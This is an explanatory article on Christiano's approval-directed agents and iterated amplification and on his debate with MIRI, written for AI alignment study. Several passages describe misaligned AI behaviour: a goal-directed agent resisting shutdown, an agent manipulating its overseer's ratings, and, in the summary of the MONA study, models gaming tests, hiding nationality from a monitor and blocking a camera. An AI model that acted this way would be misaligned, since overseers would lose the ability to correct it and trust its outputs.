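# Paul Christiano's essays on approval-directed agents and iterated amplification, 2014–2018

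## What Christiano and MIRI disagreed about

Paul Christiano is a computer scientist who works on AI alignment, the problem of building AI systems that try to do what the people running them want. Between 2014 and 2018, mostly in short, informal blog posts, he proposed a programme for solving this problem, which he first called "AI control", with ordinary machine learning. Two ideas recur in these posts. An approval-directed agent takes the action it expects its overseer, the person or system judging it, would rate highest after long consideration. Iterated amplification gives an AI time, tools or many copies of itself, which makes the combined system slower but more capable, then trains a fast AI to match that system, and repeats the process.

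Some of Christiano's closest readers worked at or around the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit whose founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, had written about the dangers of advanced AI since the early 2000s. They agreed with Christiano that advanced AI could be catastrophic, but disagreed about what researchers needed to understand before anyone built it.

Christiano came to the subject from theoretical computer science. He has a mathematics degree from MIT and a doctorate from the University of California, Berkeley, according to NIST (2024), the US standards agency, where he later worked. His field was learning theory, the mathematical study of what an algorithm can learn and from how much data. He wrote the early essays as a graduate student, and Open Philanthropy's *Paul Christiano, PhD Student, Theory of Computing Group* (2015) is based on a conversation the grant-maker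 had with him then. He finished his doctorate in 2017, according to Daniel Filan, who interviewed him, and went on to OpenAI. There he led the research for *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*, as METR's *Paul Christiano* notes, and later ran the team working on aligning language models. He had also worked with MIRI's researchers on a formal treatment of truth and probability.

### Goal-directed agents and indirect goals

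Most of these readers pictured a powerful AI as a goal-directed agent, one that chooses actions for the outcomes it expects them to produce. MIRI's *Ensuring smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive outcome*, the text of a talk that Nate Soares gave at Google as MIRI's executive director, uses a toy example from the film *Fantasia*, in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron. Suppose the enchantment is a program with a scoring function U, which equals 1 if the cauldron is full and 0 if it is empty. The program searches the available actions *a* for one that makes the expected score, E[U | *a*], as high as it can.

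The broom floods the workshop, which Soares thought fairly realistic for two reasons. First, Mickey's scoring function leaves out nearly everything else he cares about. Soares's mock version of a fuller function subtracts 10 points for a flooded workshop and a million for a death, and adds 0.2 if the result is funny. Second, the program maximises its expected score, so capping the score at 1 doesn't make it stop. A broom that assigns a 99.9% probability to the cauldron being full can still raise that probability, so it keeps fetching water in case there is a leak. A slightly wrong goal could therefore be disastrous, because the better a system is at searching, the further it goes in whatever direction the scoring function failed to rule out.

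Switching the broom off is hard, because a stopped broom scores badly and a clever enough broom can foresee that. Programmers could award points for stopping when someone presses a button, but then the broom gains by influencing whether anyone presses it. They could add a correcting term so that the broom expects the same score whether or not the button is pressed. Soares explained that this fails too, because the broom then acts as though the button will never be pressed and would let a programmer delete the button's code.

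If nobody can write down the right goal for an AI, it may still be possible to describe a process for working out what is good. The philosopher Nick Bostrom called this approach indirect normativity. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) describes a version, taken from Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, in which the AI reasons about what its operators would conclude if they had more information and more time to think.

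In *A formalization of indirect normativity* (2012), Christiano offered what he believed was the first exact specification of a goal that would not obviously end terribly if an AI pursued it without restrictions, though he wrote in the abstract that he did not think it was an adequate solution. An AI with such a goal is still a goal-directed agent. It pursues whatever the formal definition picks out, so a mistake in the definition could be disastrous.

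### Why MIRI wanted theory first

MIRI set out its research programme in December 2014, in an overview with six supporting papers. In 2016 it gave the overview the title "Agent Foundations", to tell the programme apart from a second one it was starting, as a later note in MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014) explains. Agent foundations is the theory of idealised agents. How should an agent model a world that contains the agent itself? What makes a decision rational? How confident should one be in a mathematical claim that one has no time to prove? The agenda also took in value learning and corrigibility, which for MIRI meant designing an agent with no incentive to resist correction. (Christiano would use the second word more broadly, for a disposition to keep the operators informed and in control.)

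Soares and Fallenstein argued that studying these topics would help prevent AI from harming people, because testing has limits. They cited an experiment in which a simple evolutionary algorithm, set to design an oscillator, used the circuit board's tracks as a radio to pick up a signal from nearby computers. No one had thought to rule that out. They argued that a system much smarter than its designers would find many more unexpected solutions, so good behaviour in tests and an intuition that it will continue are not enough. The designers also need to know exactly what problem the system is supposed to solve.

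Soares and Fallenstein used computer chess as their model. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess, because no move follows necessarily from the position on the board. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an idealised solution, which was to lay out the tree of all possible continuations and work backwards from the endings. No computer can search the whole tree, but programmers can use Shannon's solution to understand what a practical program should approximate. Soares and Fallenstein thought no one had yet described an equivalent solution for general intelligence. Soares made the point more bluntly in the Google talk, saying that he could not write a program that put a strawberry on a plate without catastrophic side effects, however large the computer.

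The chess story may not support so strong a conclusion. Soares and Fallenstein acknowledged that application has often come before theory, but claimed that in this field the order must not be left to chance. Critics could reply that the systems people end up building may look nothing like the idealised agents.

Christiano disagreed with the agenda over another of its criteria. Soares and Fallenstein chose problems that they thought people could not safely hand over to an AI. Someone who understands probability theory could ask a machine for better approximations to it, but someone who had never heard of probability would struggle even to state the request and could not check the answer. Worse, a machine with reasons to manipulate its programmers cannot be trusted with any research problem, especially the problem of making it trustworthy.

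Their clearest example was an AI that designs its own successor. The AI cannot check everything the successor will do, because a successor whose every action it could predict would be no smarter than it is. So it has to trust the successor's reasoning in general. But results going back to Kurt Gödel show that a sufficiently strong formal system cannot prove its own consistency, so an agent that relies on such proofs has trouble trusting a successor that reasons the same way. Soares and Fallenstein called this the Löbian obstacle, and MIRI put a good deal of work into it.

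### Christiano's case for delegating the problem

In *Stable self-improvement as an AI safety problem*, Christiano argued that this work was probably not a priority. Suppose an agent A shares our values, summarized by a function U, and estimates any quantity at least as well as we do. To decide whether to build a successor B, A needs to estimate the expected value of U given that B exists. By assumption, A will not predictably get this estimate wrong, so it weighs the creation of B correctly without a special theory of self-trust. Christiano concluded that researchers would probably solve stable self-improvement on the way to human-level AI, and that they could probably delegate whatever remained to a human-level AI.

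Christiano then considered reasons the problem might matter anyway. One was that a long chain of successors might demand extreme confidence at every step. He replied that the chain is short, because ten improvements of 30% each multiply efficiency by about 13.8, and by then the AI's better design ability has made the early work obsolete. He added that older versions can watch newer ones operate. The bugs to fear are those that leave a program behaving almost exactly as intended while changing what it optimises for, and he thought these much easier to avoid than bugs in general. His case depends heavily on this last claim, which he gave as an opinion with little argument.

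On the problem Gödel's theorem raises for self-trust, Christiano thought that people trust themselves because of their track record, not as a matter of logic, and that new evidence can override this trust. For example, if I assign 49% to the sentence "I assign this sentence less than 50% probability" and then notice that I have done so, I change my mind and believe it. On this view, one's own past judgments are evidence, much like a wise colleague's, and the paradoxes become much less troubling. Decision theory was also on MIRI's list, and in *Indirect decision theory* Christiano found the case for studying it now "weaker and more subtle than is often assumed".

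Christiano's argument is weakest in its first assumption, that we have an agent that shares our values. Benya Fallenstein, the co-author of MIRI's agenda, questioned this assumption in the reply *Trustworthy automated philosophy?* Fallenstein accepted that if people had such an agent, and if its design were clean enough for them to understand, ten or twenty supervised improvements could plausibly produce something far better than a human team at making AI reasoning reliable. But Fallenstein was unsure that people could build the first agent in time and be justified in trusting it. They would need confidence that it was really pursuing the goals they gave it and that it would still reason well about problems unlike any in its tests. For the most critical steps, Fallenstein had been counting on something close to formal proof, which Christiano's plan did not include.

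MIRI's researchers differed on this. By Fallenstein's account, Yudkowsky worried mainly about the goals and Fallenstein mainly about the reasoning. Yudkowsky first held that if an AI could prove fifty interesting theorems, and top mathematicians then reviewed and approved them, it could be expected to keep its goals through an intelligence explosion, whether or not people wanted it to have those goals.

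Christiano and MIRI also had different goals. Bergal (2019), summarising a conversation with Christiano, reported that he wanted aligned AI that could compete with unaligned AI, while MIRI aimed for a narrow aligned AI that would not destroy the world. *Paul's research agenda FAQ*, a later guide to his views by another writer, describes a hopeful scenario in which people first build AI that stays under its operators' control, the AI helps to secure a peace, and researchers then solve MIRI's foundational problems without time pressure.

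### Reward and imitation

Most of Christiano's essays can be read as attempts to supply the missing agent, which he wanted to build with learning methods that already existed.

In reinforcement learning, a program acts, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts itself to get more reward in future. Its rule for choosing actions is its policy, and training searches for the policy with the highest expected total reward. The reward can be a game score or come from people. In the OpenAI work on human preferences, people compared pairs of short clips of an agent's behaviour, a second network learned to predict their choices, and the agent trained with those predictions as its reward.

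MIRI had long objected to training agents on reward. Soares and Fallenstein argued that an agent very good at maximising a signal may do it by seizing the channel that delivers the signal, and that punishing its early attempts might only teach it to hide them. Soares also worried that training does not settle what a system ends up pursuing. Natural selection "trained" humans for reproduction alone, but humans invented birth control. Christiano has never dismissed the danger of training on reward. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he wrote that training agents to get as much reward as they can might lead them to undermine human control, and that recent incidents suggest the danger is more than theoretical.

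Imitation learning gives the program no reward to pursue. The program studies records of what a demonstrator did in various situations and learns to do the same. But someone has to be able to perform the task, and a copy will not usually be much better than the original. Learning from reward requires less of people, who can often recognise a good result without being able to produce one. (A third method, inverse reinforcement learning, infers from a person's behaviour what reward that person seems to be maximising. Soares and Fallenstein thought it a good start that left many questions open.) Both imitation and human-supplied reward run into trouble once the machine's work is beyond what people can do or judge, a problem amplification was meant to solve.

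### What persuasion would look like

A "MIRI-adjacent reader" is a researcher who worked at MIRI, or who took part in its forum or in technical discussion on LessWrong, the community site where much of this argument took place. Saying that Christiano persuaded such a reader could mean that the reader came to think an idea deserved attention, began working on its problems, or came to believe that the scheme would succeed. Each of these can happen without the next. For example, a critic who spends a month looking for a flaw in a proposal is working on its problems but may not believe it will succeed.

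Fallenstein replied that the argument about a short chain of improvements was new to them, thanked Christiano for it, and reported updating "significantly" towards the plan. Fallenstein also expected to shift somewhat towards problems that covered a wider range of ways to model self-improvement. But Fallenstein still had enough doubt about whether the plan would work to continue with approaches based on something like formal proof. Fallenstein credited the change to later conversations with Yudkowsky and Soares as well as to the post, so it is unclear how much of it was due to the post alone.

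Three of Christiano's habits might help explain any persuading he did: he stated objections beside his proposals, gave explicit probabilities, and published many small posts instead of one treatise. The post that moved Fallenstein shows these habits only in part. It is short, and in it Christiano addressed the opposing arguments one at a time under their own headings, though mostly to rebut them rather than to admit weaknesses in a plan of his own. He wrote that he was "skeptical" and that his "intuition" ran the other way, but he gave no probability. Fallenstein wrote about the argument and did not mention how Christiano had presented it.

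## "Approval-directed agents" (2014)

In December 2014, the month MIRI published its agenda, Christiano described a candidate for the missing agent. He posted "Approval-directed agents" on Medium on 1 December and linked to it from LessWrong. He called using Medium an experiment, since readers there could comment on single sentences. Arbital, a site for explanatory articles, has a copy of the essay titled *Approval directed agents*.

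Instead of asking how to make a machine's goals agreeable to humans, Christiano asked whether it was possible to do without the goals.

### Hugh and Arthur

The essay describes a human overseer, Hugh, and an AI, Arthur. Before acting, Arthur estimates the rating R(*a*) that Hugh would give each available action *a* if Hugh thought about it at length. Arthur then takes the action with the highest expected rating, E[R(*a*)].

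Arthur's rule looks a lot like the one the broom followed when it flooded Mickey Mouse's workshop, except that Arthur's score depends on what Hugh thinks of the action rather than on the state of the cauldron. Hugh would give a low rating to carrying one more bucket into a flooded room, so Arthur wouldn't do it.

Arthur can't do better than Hugh can recognise. In chess, Arthur plays the moves that Hugh thinks are good, which may not be the moves that win. His performance is limited by Hugh's judgment and by his own skill at predicting it. Christiano wrote that the weaker of Arthur and Hugh sets the limit, because Arthur acts only when an action looks good to both of them. This is slightly generous to the proposal, because the rule doesn't take Arthur's own opinion into account. If Arthur can see that a move loses but that Hugh would rate it very highly, he plays it.

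Christiano gave five reasons why Hugh might still want such an assistant:

- Hugh doesn't actually have to rate anything, because Arthur only predicts what he would say. One Hugh can oversee many Arthurs from the beach.
- The hypothetical Hugh can think about each decision for much longer than the real one could afford to.
- He can rate much smaller decisions. In chess, he might rate Arthur's choice of which line to examine next instead of the final move. If Arthur makes billions of these choices a second, each with Hugh's full attention behind it, the whole system could be much smarter than Hugh.
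- He can have extra resources, such as powerful computers, many assistants or the benefit of hindsight.
- He can improve over time. Arthur could advise him on how to define a better overseer, help him with the ratings, or act as the overseer of a more powerful successor.

Sparing Hugh the work saves him time but doesn't raise the limit. Extra time and assistants do raise it, but they also make Arthur's job harder, because he has to predict deliberation that nobody has ever carried out.

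Rating small decisions has a different problem. A reader on LessWrong objected that Hugh can't judge a small action without knowing what it is for. Moving a foot, for example, could be the first step towards releasing a nanovirus. Christiano replied that Hugh would rate actions by how well they served his goals, and that Arthur would have to predict those ratings. But then Hugh needs to know the plan behind each step, and he may not understand a plan much cleverer than any he could make himself.

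That leaves Arthur's help as the most important of the five. Christiano developed this idea in short follow-up posts on "approval-directed bootstrapping" and HCH (an idealised person who consults copies of the same arrangement), and it later grew into iterated amplification. He also discussed it on LessWrong, when a reader of his round-up *Recent AI safety work* asked how Arthur differed from a digital copy of Hugh. Christiano answered that Arthur predicts Hugh's approval the way a goal-directed agent predicts consequences, without simulating Hugh in full, so people could build a crude version immediately. Hugh can also use Arthur's help in deciding what to approve, so Arthur ends up maximising the approval of the two together. With unlimited computing power, the result would be a copy of Hugh with unlimited time and the ability to delegate to further copies.

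### The claimed advantages

Christiano expected approval to be easier to define than a goal and more forgiving of mistakes. An overseer who judged outcomes directly might have to evaluate the entire future of the universe, which he thought "impractical overkill" for the agents people would build soon. He argued that people could instead start with simple agents and overseers and scale both up together. For this to end well, he wrote, the simple overseers only have to approve of the move to more powerful ones and be able to recognise appropriate improvements.

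The second condition is demanding because it raises the same difficulty as an AI that designs its own successor. Small steps make each judgment easier but require more of them. Christiano wrote that he expected the process to converge, but he didn't argue that the errors would shrink from one step to the next.

He also argued that approval-directed agents avoid lock-in. An AI built with the wrong goal, a bad decision theory or a bad attitude towards infinity may never correct the mistake on its own. An approval-directed agent makes few such commitments. When something unforeseen happens, it does what Hugh would approve of, so Hugh doesn't have to settle the matter in advance. If Hugh wants, the agent can change its own reasoning and even its overseer.

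Lock-in could return through a change of overseer. If a manipulator talks Hugh into approving a replacement, only the replacement's approval counts from then on, and the replacement may never approve a change back. Christiano reassured readers that the overseer may change but the overseer's values are stable. He didn't argue for this, and later in the essay he conceded that thinking for a very long time might alter his own priorities.

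The third claim was that approval-directed agents fail gracefully. If Hugh is apathetic and rates actions superficially, Arthur becomes half-hearted, and Hugh notices and fixes the problem. By contrast, an agent with a slightly wrong goal has a reason to hide the error from the people who would correct it.

An attentive but mistaken Hugh is a harder case than an apathetic one, because he would give a high rating to some harmful action he doesn't understand. Arthur looks for the action with the highest rating, so he tends to find such mistakes. If a thousand equally good actions have ratings with independent, normally distributed errors, the top-rated action is overrated by about 3.2 standard deviations on average. With a million actions, the figure is about 4.9. This does no harm if the actions are equally good, but it could be disastrous if a few of them are catastrophes that Hugh misjudges.

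Readers made the point more vividly, warning that if Arthur considers enough actions, he will find one whose description alone brainwashes Hugh into approving. In 2018 Christiano replied to one of them that Hugh should ideally be smarter than the process that proposes actions, and that searching over single actions is safer than searching over long sequences. Under a later Arbital post about such agents, Christiano noted that Yudkowsky objected to the post's optimism about robustness, apparently because of the generalisations that a predictor of humans would form. Graceful failure is plausible when Hugh is careless, but much less so when his mistakes are systematic and Arthur is good at finding actions that Hugh rates highly.

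### The bridge

Even if Hugh makes no mistakes, he can make Arthur reckless by using the rating scale badly. Christiano suggested that in simple environments Hugh could rate the best action 1 and everything else 0. He then gave an example where this goes wrong, in which Arthur is deciding whether to drive across a bridge. Arthur thinks there is a 1% chance that the bridge will collapse, and that Hugh knows for certain whether it will.

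If the bridge is sound, crossing is the best action and gets a rating of 1. If it is going to collapse, the detour does. Arthur doesn't know which, so he expects a rating of 0.99 for crossing and 0.01 for the detour. He crosses, taking a 1% risk of death to save a little time.

A rating of 0 doesn't distinguish a slight delay from a fatal fall. Christiano proposed that Hugh give a very bad rating to crossing a bridge that collapses and only a small penalty to being too cautious. His essay has no figures, but suppose a safe crossing gets 1, the detour 0.995 and a collapse 0.

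| Rating scheme | Action | Bridge holds (99%) | Bridge collapses (1%) | Expected rating |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Best action gets 1 | Cross | 1 | 0 | 0.99 |
| Best action gets 1 | Detour | 0 | 1 | 0.01 |
| Ratings follow utilities | Cross | 1 | 0 | 0.99 |
| Ratings follow utilities | Detour | 0.995 | 0.995 | 0.995 |

Now Arthur takes the detour, but only by a thin margin. If the detour were rated 0.98, he would cross. So Hugh has to judge roughly how much worse a collapse is than a delay, which is the kind of judgment that people find hard to write into a goal. But he only has to make it for the choice at hand, not for every possible state of the world.

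Christiano's other remedy was for Hugh to rate the decision by what Arthur knew when he made it, so that crossing gets a high rating only if Arthur knows that the bridge is safe. He thought Hugh should probably do both. Either way, it helps if Hugh understands what Arthur is thinking and why. Christiano later treated this as a separate research problem, which he called "informed oversight".

### Learning approval from examples

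Arthur also needs a way to find out what "Hugh's approval" refers to. Christiano set aside how a sophisticated AI works and imagined three black boxes that might do the hard part.

A system that can assign a probability to any sentence in ordinary language is the easiest to use. The programmer asks how Hugh would rate an action from 0 to 1 if he understood the situation and had a few hours to decide, then repeats the question for every action. At the other extreme, a system that handles only exact mathematical statements would need a formal definition of approval. Christiano had written such definitions but was "pretty hesitant" about them.

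Christiano was least comfortable with a system that only learns from examples. In this system, Hugh enters ratings from time to time, including ratings for actions that Arthur didn't take, and Arthur acts on his prediction of what Hugh will enter. Christiano compared this with AIXI, a theoretical agent that uses unlimited computing power to maximise its future reward. AIXI would seize control of its reward if it could, but Arthur, he claimed, "will make no effort to manipulate these judgments".

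A reader challenged this claim, and the exchange clarified it. Suppose Hugh initially rates action X 0.5 and action Y 0.6. Doing X would make him more generous, adding 0.2 to all his ratings, but he would still rate Y 0.1 higher than X. An agent that maximises the reward it receives would do X, because X would earn 0.7 from the more generous Hugh and Y would earn 0.6. Arthur compares the ratings that the same Hugh gives to both actions, so Y scores higher whether or not Hugh has become more generous.

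The protection fails if Arthur can change which action Hugh prefers. Suppose Arthur can either do nothing or hack Hugh's mind. An ordinary Hugh rates doing nothing 1 and hacking 0, and a hacked Hugh does the reverse. If *p* is the probability Arthur assigns to a hacked Hugh entering the ratings, the expected rating is 1 − *p* for doing nothing and *p* for hacking. So Arthur hacks Hugh when *p* is above one half, which means he already thinks he probably will. Christiano accepted that such a belief could become a self-fulfilling prophecy. He thought that small actions would make the attack difficult, and that it would help to define approval as the rating Hugh would give if the action never happened.

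Christiano wrote in the essay that he wouldn't want to use learning from examples in a high-stakes situation. He later added a note saying that he now believed he could target systems trained almost entirely by gradient descent (the standard method for reducing a neural network's errors), and that these most resembled learning from examples.

### Objections inside the essay

Christiano discussed objections throughout the essay and included a section headed "Problems", saying it would be sloppy to end without one. He gave real answers to some objections and put off others.

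The most serious objection is that Arthur may have internal goals. To predict what Hugh will approve of, Arthur has to decide which calculations to run, and he might choose them because they lead to good predictions, which is goal-directed behaviour. Christiano replied that these internal decisions could be approval-directed too, with Arthur running a calculation because Hugh would approve of running it. An agent built like this wouldn't look for errors in Hugh's ratings, since Hugh wouldn't approve of the search.

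This helps only if many small approved steps add up to behaviour that Hugh would approve of as a whole. Christiano said that they do if Hugh is "coherent". But he also wrote that a system made of approval-directed parts may make decisions too subtle for Hugh to understand, and he called this "a feature, not a bug". Such decisions are how the system gets to be smarter than Hugh, but they also mean that Hugh can't check the whole, so its safety depends entirely on how the parts combine. Christiano called avoiding internal goals probably the most important question for follow-up work, and guessed that the answer would be "it depends on how AI plays out".

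Christiano also discussed black-box search, in which developers try out many possible agents and keep those that behave well, learning little about how they work inside. He argued that this probably couldn't produce approval-directed agents, because an agent that earns approval in tests need not seek approval in general, much as humans, in Soares's example, didn't end up pursuing reproduction. He thought developers were unlikely to build AI this way. In another later note, he wrote that black-box search or gradient descent could probably produce approval-directed agents after all, and that his priority was to handle this case or find out exactly what the obstacle was.

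He dealt more successfully with a possible infinite regress. If Arthur needs Hugh's approval for every step, he also needs it for each step of working out whether Hugh approves, and so on. Christiano pointed out that a program moves data between registers because that is its next instruction. Goal-directed agents also ultimately rely on instructions and rules of thumb that somebody chose because they seemed useful. This resolves the logical puzzle but doesn't guarantee that a learned rule of thumb will be harmless.

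Long reflection could also change the overseer. A Hugh who thinks for a thousand years, or who discovers that he is inside a thought experiment, might stop caring about the real world. Christiano admitted that this was a severe problem for his own 2012 formalisation of indirect normativity. He proposed defining approval more modestly, as what Hugh would say after a few hours at his desk under completely normal conditions. This is a good answer, but it gives up very long deliberation, which was one of his ways to make Hugh a better judge. He hoped to make up for this by strengthening the overseers gradually.

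Christiano considered how deception could arise if Hugh accidentally specified the wrong overseer. If that overseer were rational, it would approve only of actions that looked reasonable to Hugh, because otherwise Hugh would notice the bug and fix it. Christiano thought this improbable, since a botched description of Hugh is unlikely to pick out another mind as clever as Hugh. But he listed exceptions, and noted that learning from examples seemed particularly prone to them. For instance, someone else might enter false ratings, which could influence Arthur as soon as he expected them to appear. The objection therefore remained open for the kind of system Christiano went on to work with.

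Christiano was most confident about the problem of ignorance, that Arthur might fail to work out what Hugh wants. He argued that predicting approval is an ordinary prediction problem, and that even a weak reasoner can learn that Hugh tends to disapprove of actions that take control away from him. Hugh can also approve of the action "consult Hugh". Christiano suggested that in high-stakes cases Hugh should sometimes insist on being consulted even when Arthur knows the answer, so that Arthur will also ask when he wrongly thinks he knows.

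Christiano states objections beside his proposals in the essay, but it gives no evidence that he attached probabilities to them. He was "cautiously optimistic" that approval-directed agents could be as useful as goal-directed ones without an extremely powerful overseer, and "again cautiously optimistic" that people could define them by examples. In *Recent AI safety work*, he called the general line of reasoning "very promising" and described the assumption that deep learning architectures could yield human-level performance as "highly improbable", a judgment that looks worse now.

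### "Abstract approval-direction"

Christiano returned to the case about a year later. Arbital's *Abstract approval-direction* reproduces the post from his Medium blog, which he described in *Paul Christiano's AI control blog* as speculations on the design of safe, efficient AI systems. The post replaces Hugh and Arthur with an agent that picks an action *a* to maximise V(*a*), the extent to which its human operator would consider that action good "upon reflection". Christiano compared this agent with one that maximises a utility function U over outcomes.

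The new version was aimed much more directly at MIRI. Christiano argued that people could build an approval-directed agent without much of the theory of rational agents. Its designers needn't commit to a decision theory, for example, because V gives a low score to any action with recognisably repugnant consequences, whatever theory recommended it. Proving that the system maximised V would give them roughly as much reason for confidence as proving that another system maximised the right U.

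Corrigibility seemed to follow almost directly from approval-direction. Yudkowsky had described an AI that considers disassembling its user's brain to learn everything the brain contains. Christiano wrote that even an agent of modest intelligence could predict that the user wouldn't approve. Likewise, an agent that thinks it could do more good by staying on will still shut down if that is what the user would rate highest. Christiano granted that this doesn't explain how a reasoner can recognise that its own reasoning may be flawed, as it ought to be able to do. Approval-direction only passes that problem to the human.

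He also had a better argument for judging actions instead of outcomes. Suppose that an AI must choose between two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. The overseer can guide the choice without knowing where the diamond is, by working out which box is more likely to contain it given the evidence and thinking time the AI has. So the overseer needs to know as much as the AI does, but no more, which is far less than it would need to evaluate the whole future.

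That is still a lot for an overseer to know if the AI is smarter. Christiano answered that the overseer could use other AI systems to keep up. People could then carry out the reflection in the real world and train the agent on their actual judgments. He thought this turned the idea from something "very speculative" into "something we could literally build today", but said it was unclear whether the AI systems' help would be good enough.

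When he moved to real judgments, he also had to give up the claim that Arthur wouldn't try to manipulate anyone. Training on human ratings, he now wrote, creates incentives to manipulate the ratings. These apply only when a human looks at a proposed action, but that may be enough to cause problems, since the agent could come up with actions that distort the judgment of anyone who views them. He noted that some researchers considered this reason enough to reject the approach. He also conceded that the humans could reflect only for a limited time, perhaps a week, using the AI systems they already had.

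The problem of goals inside the agent also returned, since something still had to reliably maximise V. Christiano described two ways to organise the agent's internal decisions. Each could aim at a high V for the final action, or each could have its own approval function, V*ᵢ*. He preferred separate functions but also defended the simpler scheme, because he doubted that a mistake in decision theory could cause irreversible trouble inside a single action. The only possible example he could think of was extortion, in which somebody might threaten the AI's memory-management unit into forgetting a critical fact. He called it a "long shot" that a better theory of rational agents would suggest algorithms that were both effective and easy to analyse.

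His argument is strong against the view that designers must settle decision theory before they build anything, but weaker against Fallenstein's doubt about whether people could justifiably trust the first agent. Low scores for bad actions protect people only if the agent actually chooses by V, and Christiano agreed that building a reliable optimiser might be nearly as hard as solving the whole control problem. He claimed that goal-directed designs face the same difficulty, and that research on idealised agents would do little to remove it.

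### Approval in later work

A decade after the essay, researchers at Google DeepMind ran experiments on a closely related design and presented them at the International Conference on Machine Learning. Their paper, *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), studies reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward in a way its designers wouldn't want. It focuses on hacks that take several steps, where an early action sets up a later payoff and a human may not see the connection.

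MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". With ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent learns to maximise the expected value of

r(now) + γ r(next step) + γ² r(the step after) + …

where γ is a discount on later rewards. A MONA agent learns to maximise only

r(now) + approval(now)

where the approval is an overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later on. The agent can still act with the future in mind, but its foresight comes from the overseer. It gains nothing by setting up a trick that pays off three steps later, unless the setting-up itself looks good.

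Farquhar and colleagues tested this in three small environments. In one, a language model (Gemini 1.5 Flash) wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. It earned reward for correct tests, even if they covered little, and for code that passed. Ordinary training taught it to write correct but trivial tests and then bad code that passed them. With MONA, the model earned less of the measured reward but did better on thorough tests that the researchers had held back, although both methods used the same reward at each step.

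In another environment, the model rewrote loan applications without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected each one based only on the rewritten text. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. After ordinary training, the model hardly ever triggered the monitor, yet it scored higher than it could have without knowing the nationality. It had learned to hide the information in the tone of the summary, describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. When the researchers swapped the nationality labels, its score dropped sharply. The MONA model got about the best score possible without nationality, and the swap did not affect its score.

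The last environment was a grid on which an agent pushed blocks into a hole. A camera ended the game when it detected a block going in, so an agent that blocked the camera's view could score twice. The fully myopic agent didn't learn to do this, but agents that optimised over a longer horizon did.

A further experiment on the loan task bears on Christiano's distinction between approving of actions and approving of outcomes. Instead of asking a language model whether a summary looked good, the researchers let a fixed copy of the decision-maker finish the task and used the result as the approval. The summaries again contained hidden information about nationality. Approval prevented this only when it was based on how the action looked before the outcome was known.

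These environments are small, and the researchers designed them so that cheating would be rewarded. They show that the mechanism works, but not how useful such an agent would be on long, open-ended tasks. Farquhar and colleagues also said that MONA can't stop hacks that need only one step, such as telling users what they want to hear, and that the agent still has a reason to manipulate whoever gives approval. Christiano's limit applies to MONA too. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that experts first thought was a blunder and later thought was brilliant. A MONA agent would be unlikely to learn such a move, because no overseer would have seen the point of it. Partly for this reason, Farquhar and colleagues didn't recommend MONA for the systems of the time.

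In its discussion of related work, the paper credits Christiano's "Approval-directed agents" with setting out "a similar conceptual target" to its own approval signal, which the paper then formalizes and tests. The URL in the reference contains the words "model-free decisions", perhaps an earlier title.

Steven Byrnes (2026), in *"Act-based approval-directed agents", for IDA skeptics*, wrote that iterated amplification (IDA), which Christiano later built on this idea, would never work very well, but that there might still be something to approval-direction. Byrnes took up an analysis by the researcher Abram Demski, in which an agent that maximises a human's eventual evaluation will deceive or brainwash the human to raise it. If the agent instead judges its plans by what the human thinks now, the plan to brainwash the human gets a low score.

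Demski saw two obstacles, both caused by the limits on Arthur and Hugh. No human could inspect the billions of plans that an AI considers, so the AI needs a learned stand-in for the human, and the stand-in's judgments may differ from the human's. If the AI is inventing new technology, the stand-in may be unable to interpret the plans at all.

Byrnes drew an example from human psychology. Suppose Alex admires Hugh, who prizes honesty. Alex could impress the real Hugh by tricking him into thinking Alex is honest. But the Hugh Alex imagines is appalled by the plan as soon as Alex thinks of it, so Alex is less likely to go through with it. Byrnes took this as evidence that approval-direction is compatible with powerful general intelligence, but didn't know whether it could lead to a safe AI.

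## The short posts of 2014–2016 and where they appeared

An approval-directed agent is only as good as its overseer's judgment. Christiano looked for ways around this limit in many short posts on his Medium blog, "AI Control". The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of powerful technologies, supported the blog with a grant. By early 2016 Arbital had a copy of the blog, with an index of 41 titles that Christiano last edited on 2 February.

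Some of the posts are very short. *How common is imitation?* (2016) is about 230 words long. Christiano points out that people who train a machine to recognise objects, translate or transcribe speech are training it to copy human labellers, translators and transcribers. So imitation was already one of the main methods in machine learning, even though few researchers described their work that way. He adds that the difficulty with scaling up such systems is that they may stop working, not that they will become dangerous.

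Arbital readers could also comment on a page and vote on how likely a claim was to be true. In December 2015, Christiano (2015) commented that he was surprised by how confident voters were about a claim involving "arbitrarily powerful" systems. He wrote that 99% "seems clearly crazy" on one reading of the claim. He also found it odd to give arguments for a claim without any plausible way it could be false.

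Christiano also posted on MIRI's online forum for technical work on agent foundations. His round-up there, *My recent posts*, summarised about a month of his Medium posts in a line or two each. He called one technique his "current leading contender" for making an overseer more capable, but added that it was "totally unclear how well it can work". He also asked readers whether they would prefer a link to each post as he wrote it. He posted some pieces individually, including *Control and security* (2016), a one-minute read in LessWrong's archive.

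So people who worked on MIRI's problems would almost certainly have known about Christiano's writing, and Yudkowsky followed some of the posts closely enough to help name the ideas in them. Christiano credited him with the term "act-based" and with suggesting a recursive acronym, which became HCH. These suggestions are a sign of Yudkowsky's interest but don't imply that he endorsed the ideas.

### Bootstrapping

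On 21 December 2014, three weeks after "Approval-directed agents", Christiano posted a short explanation of where a smart enough overseer could come from. A weak agent that thinks for a long time can oversee an agent slightly smarter than itself. That agent can then oversee one slightly smarter still, and so on until the available technology, rather than the overseer, sets the limit. Christiano called this approval-directed bootstrapping.

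Christiano thought people could implement it in a surprisingly simple way. Suppose Arthur is considering an action. Its rating is whatever Hugh would say if, instead of letting Arthur act, someone asked Hugh to rate it. Hugh can consult Arthur before he answers. Arthur's advice is also an action that Hugh could rate, after consulting Arthur again, and so on. This defines the whole regress before Arthur has done anything.

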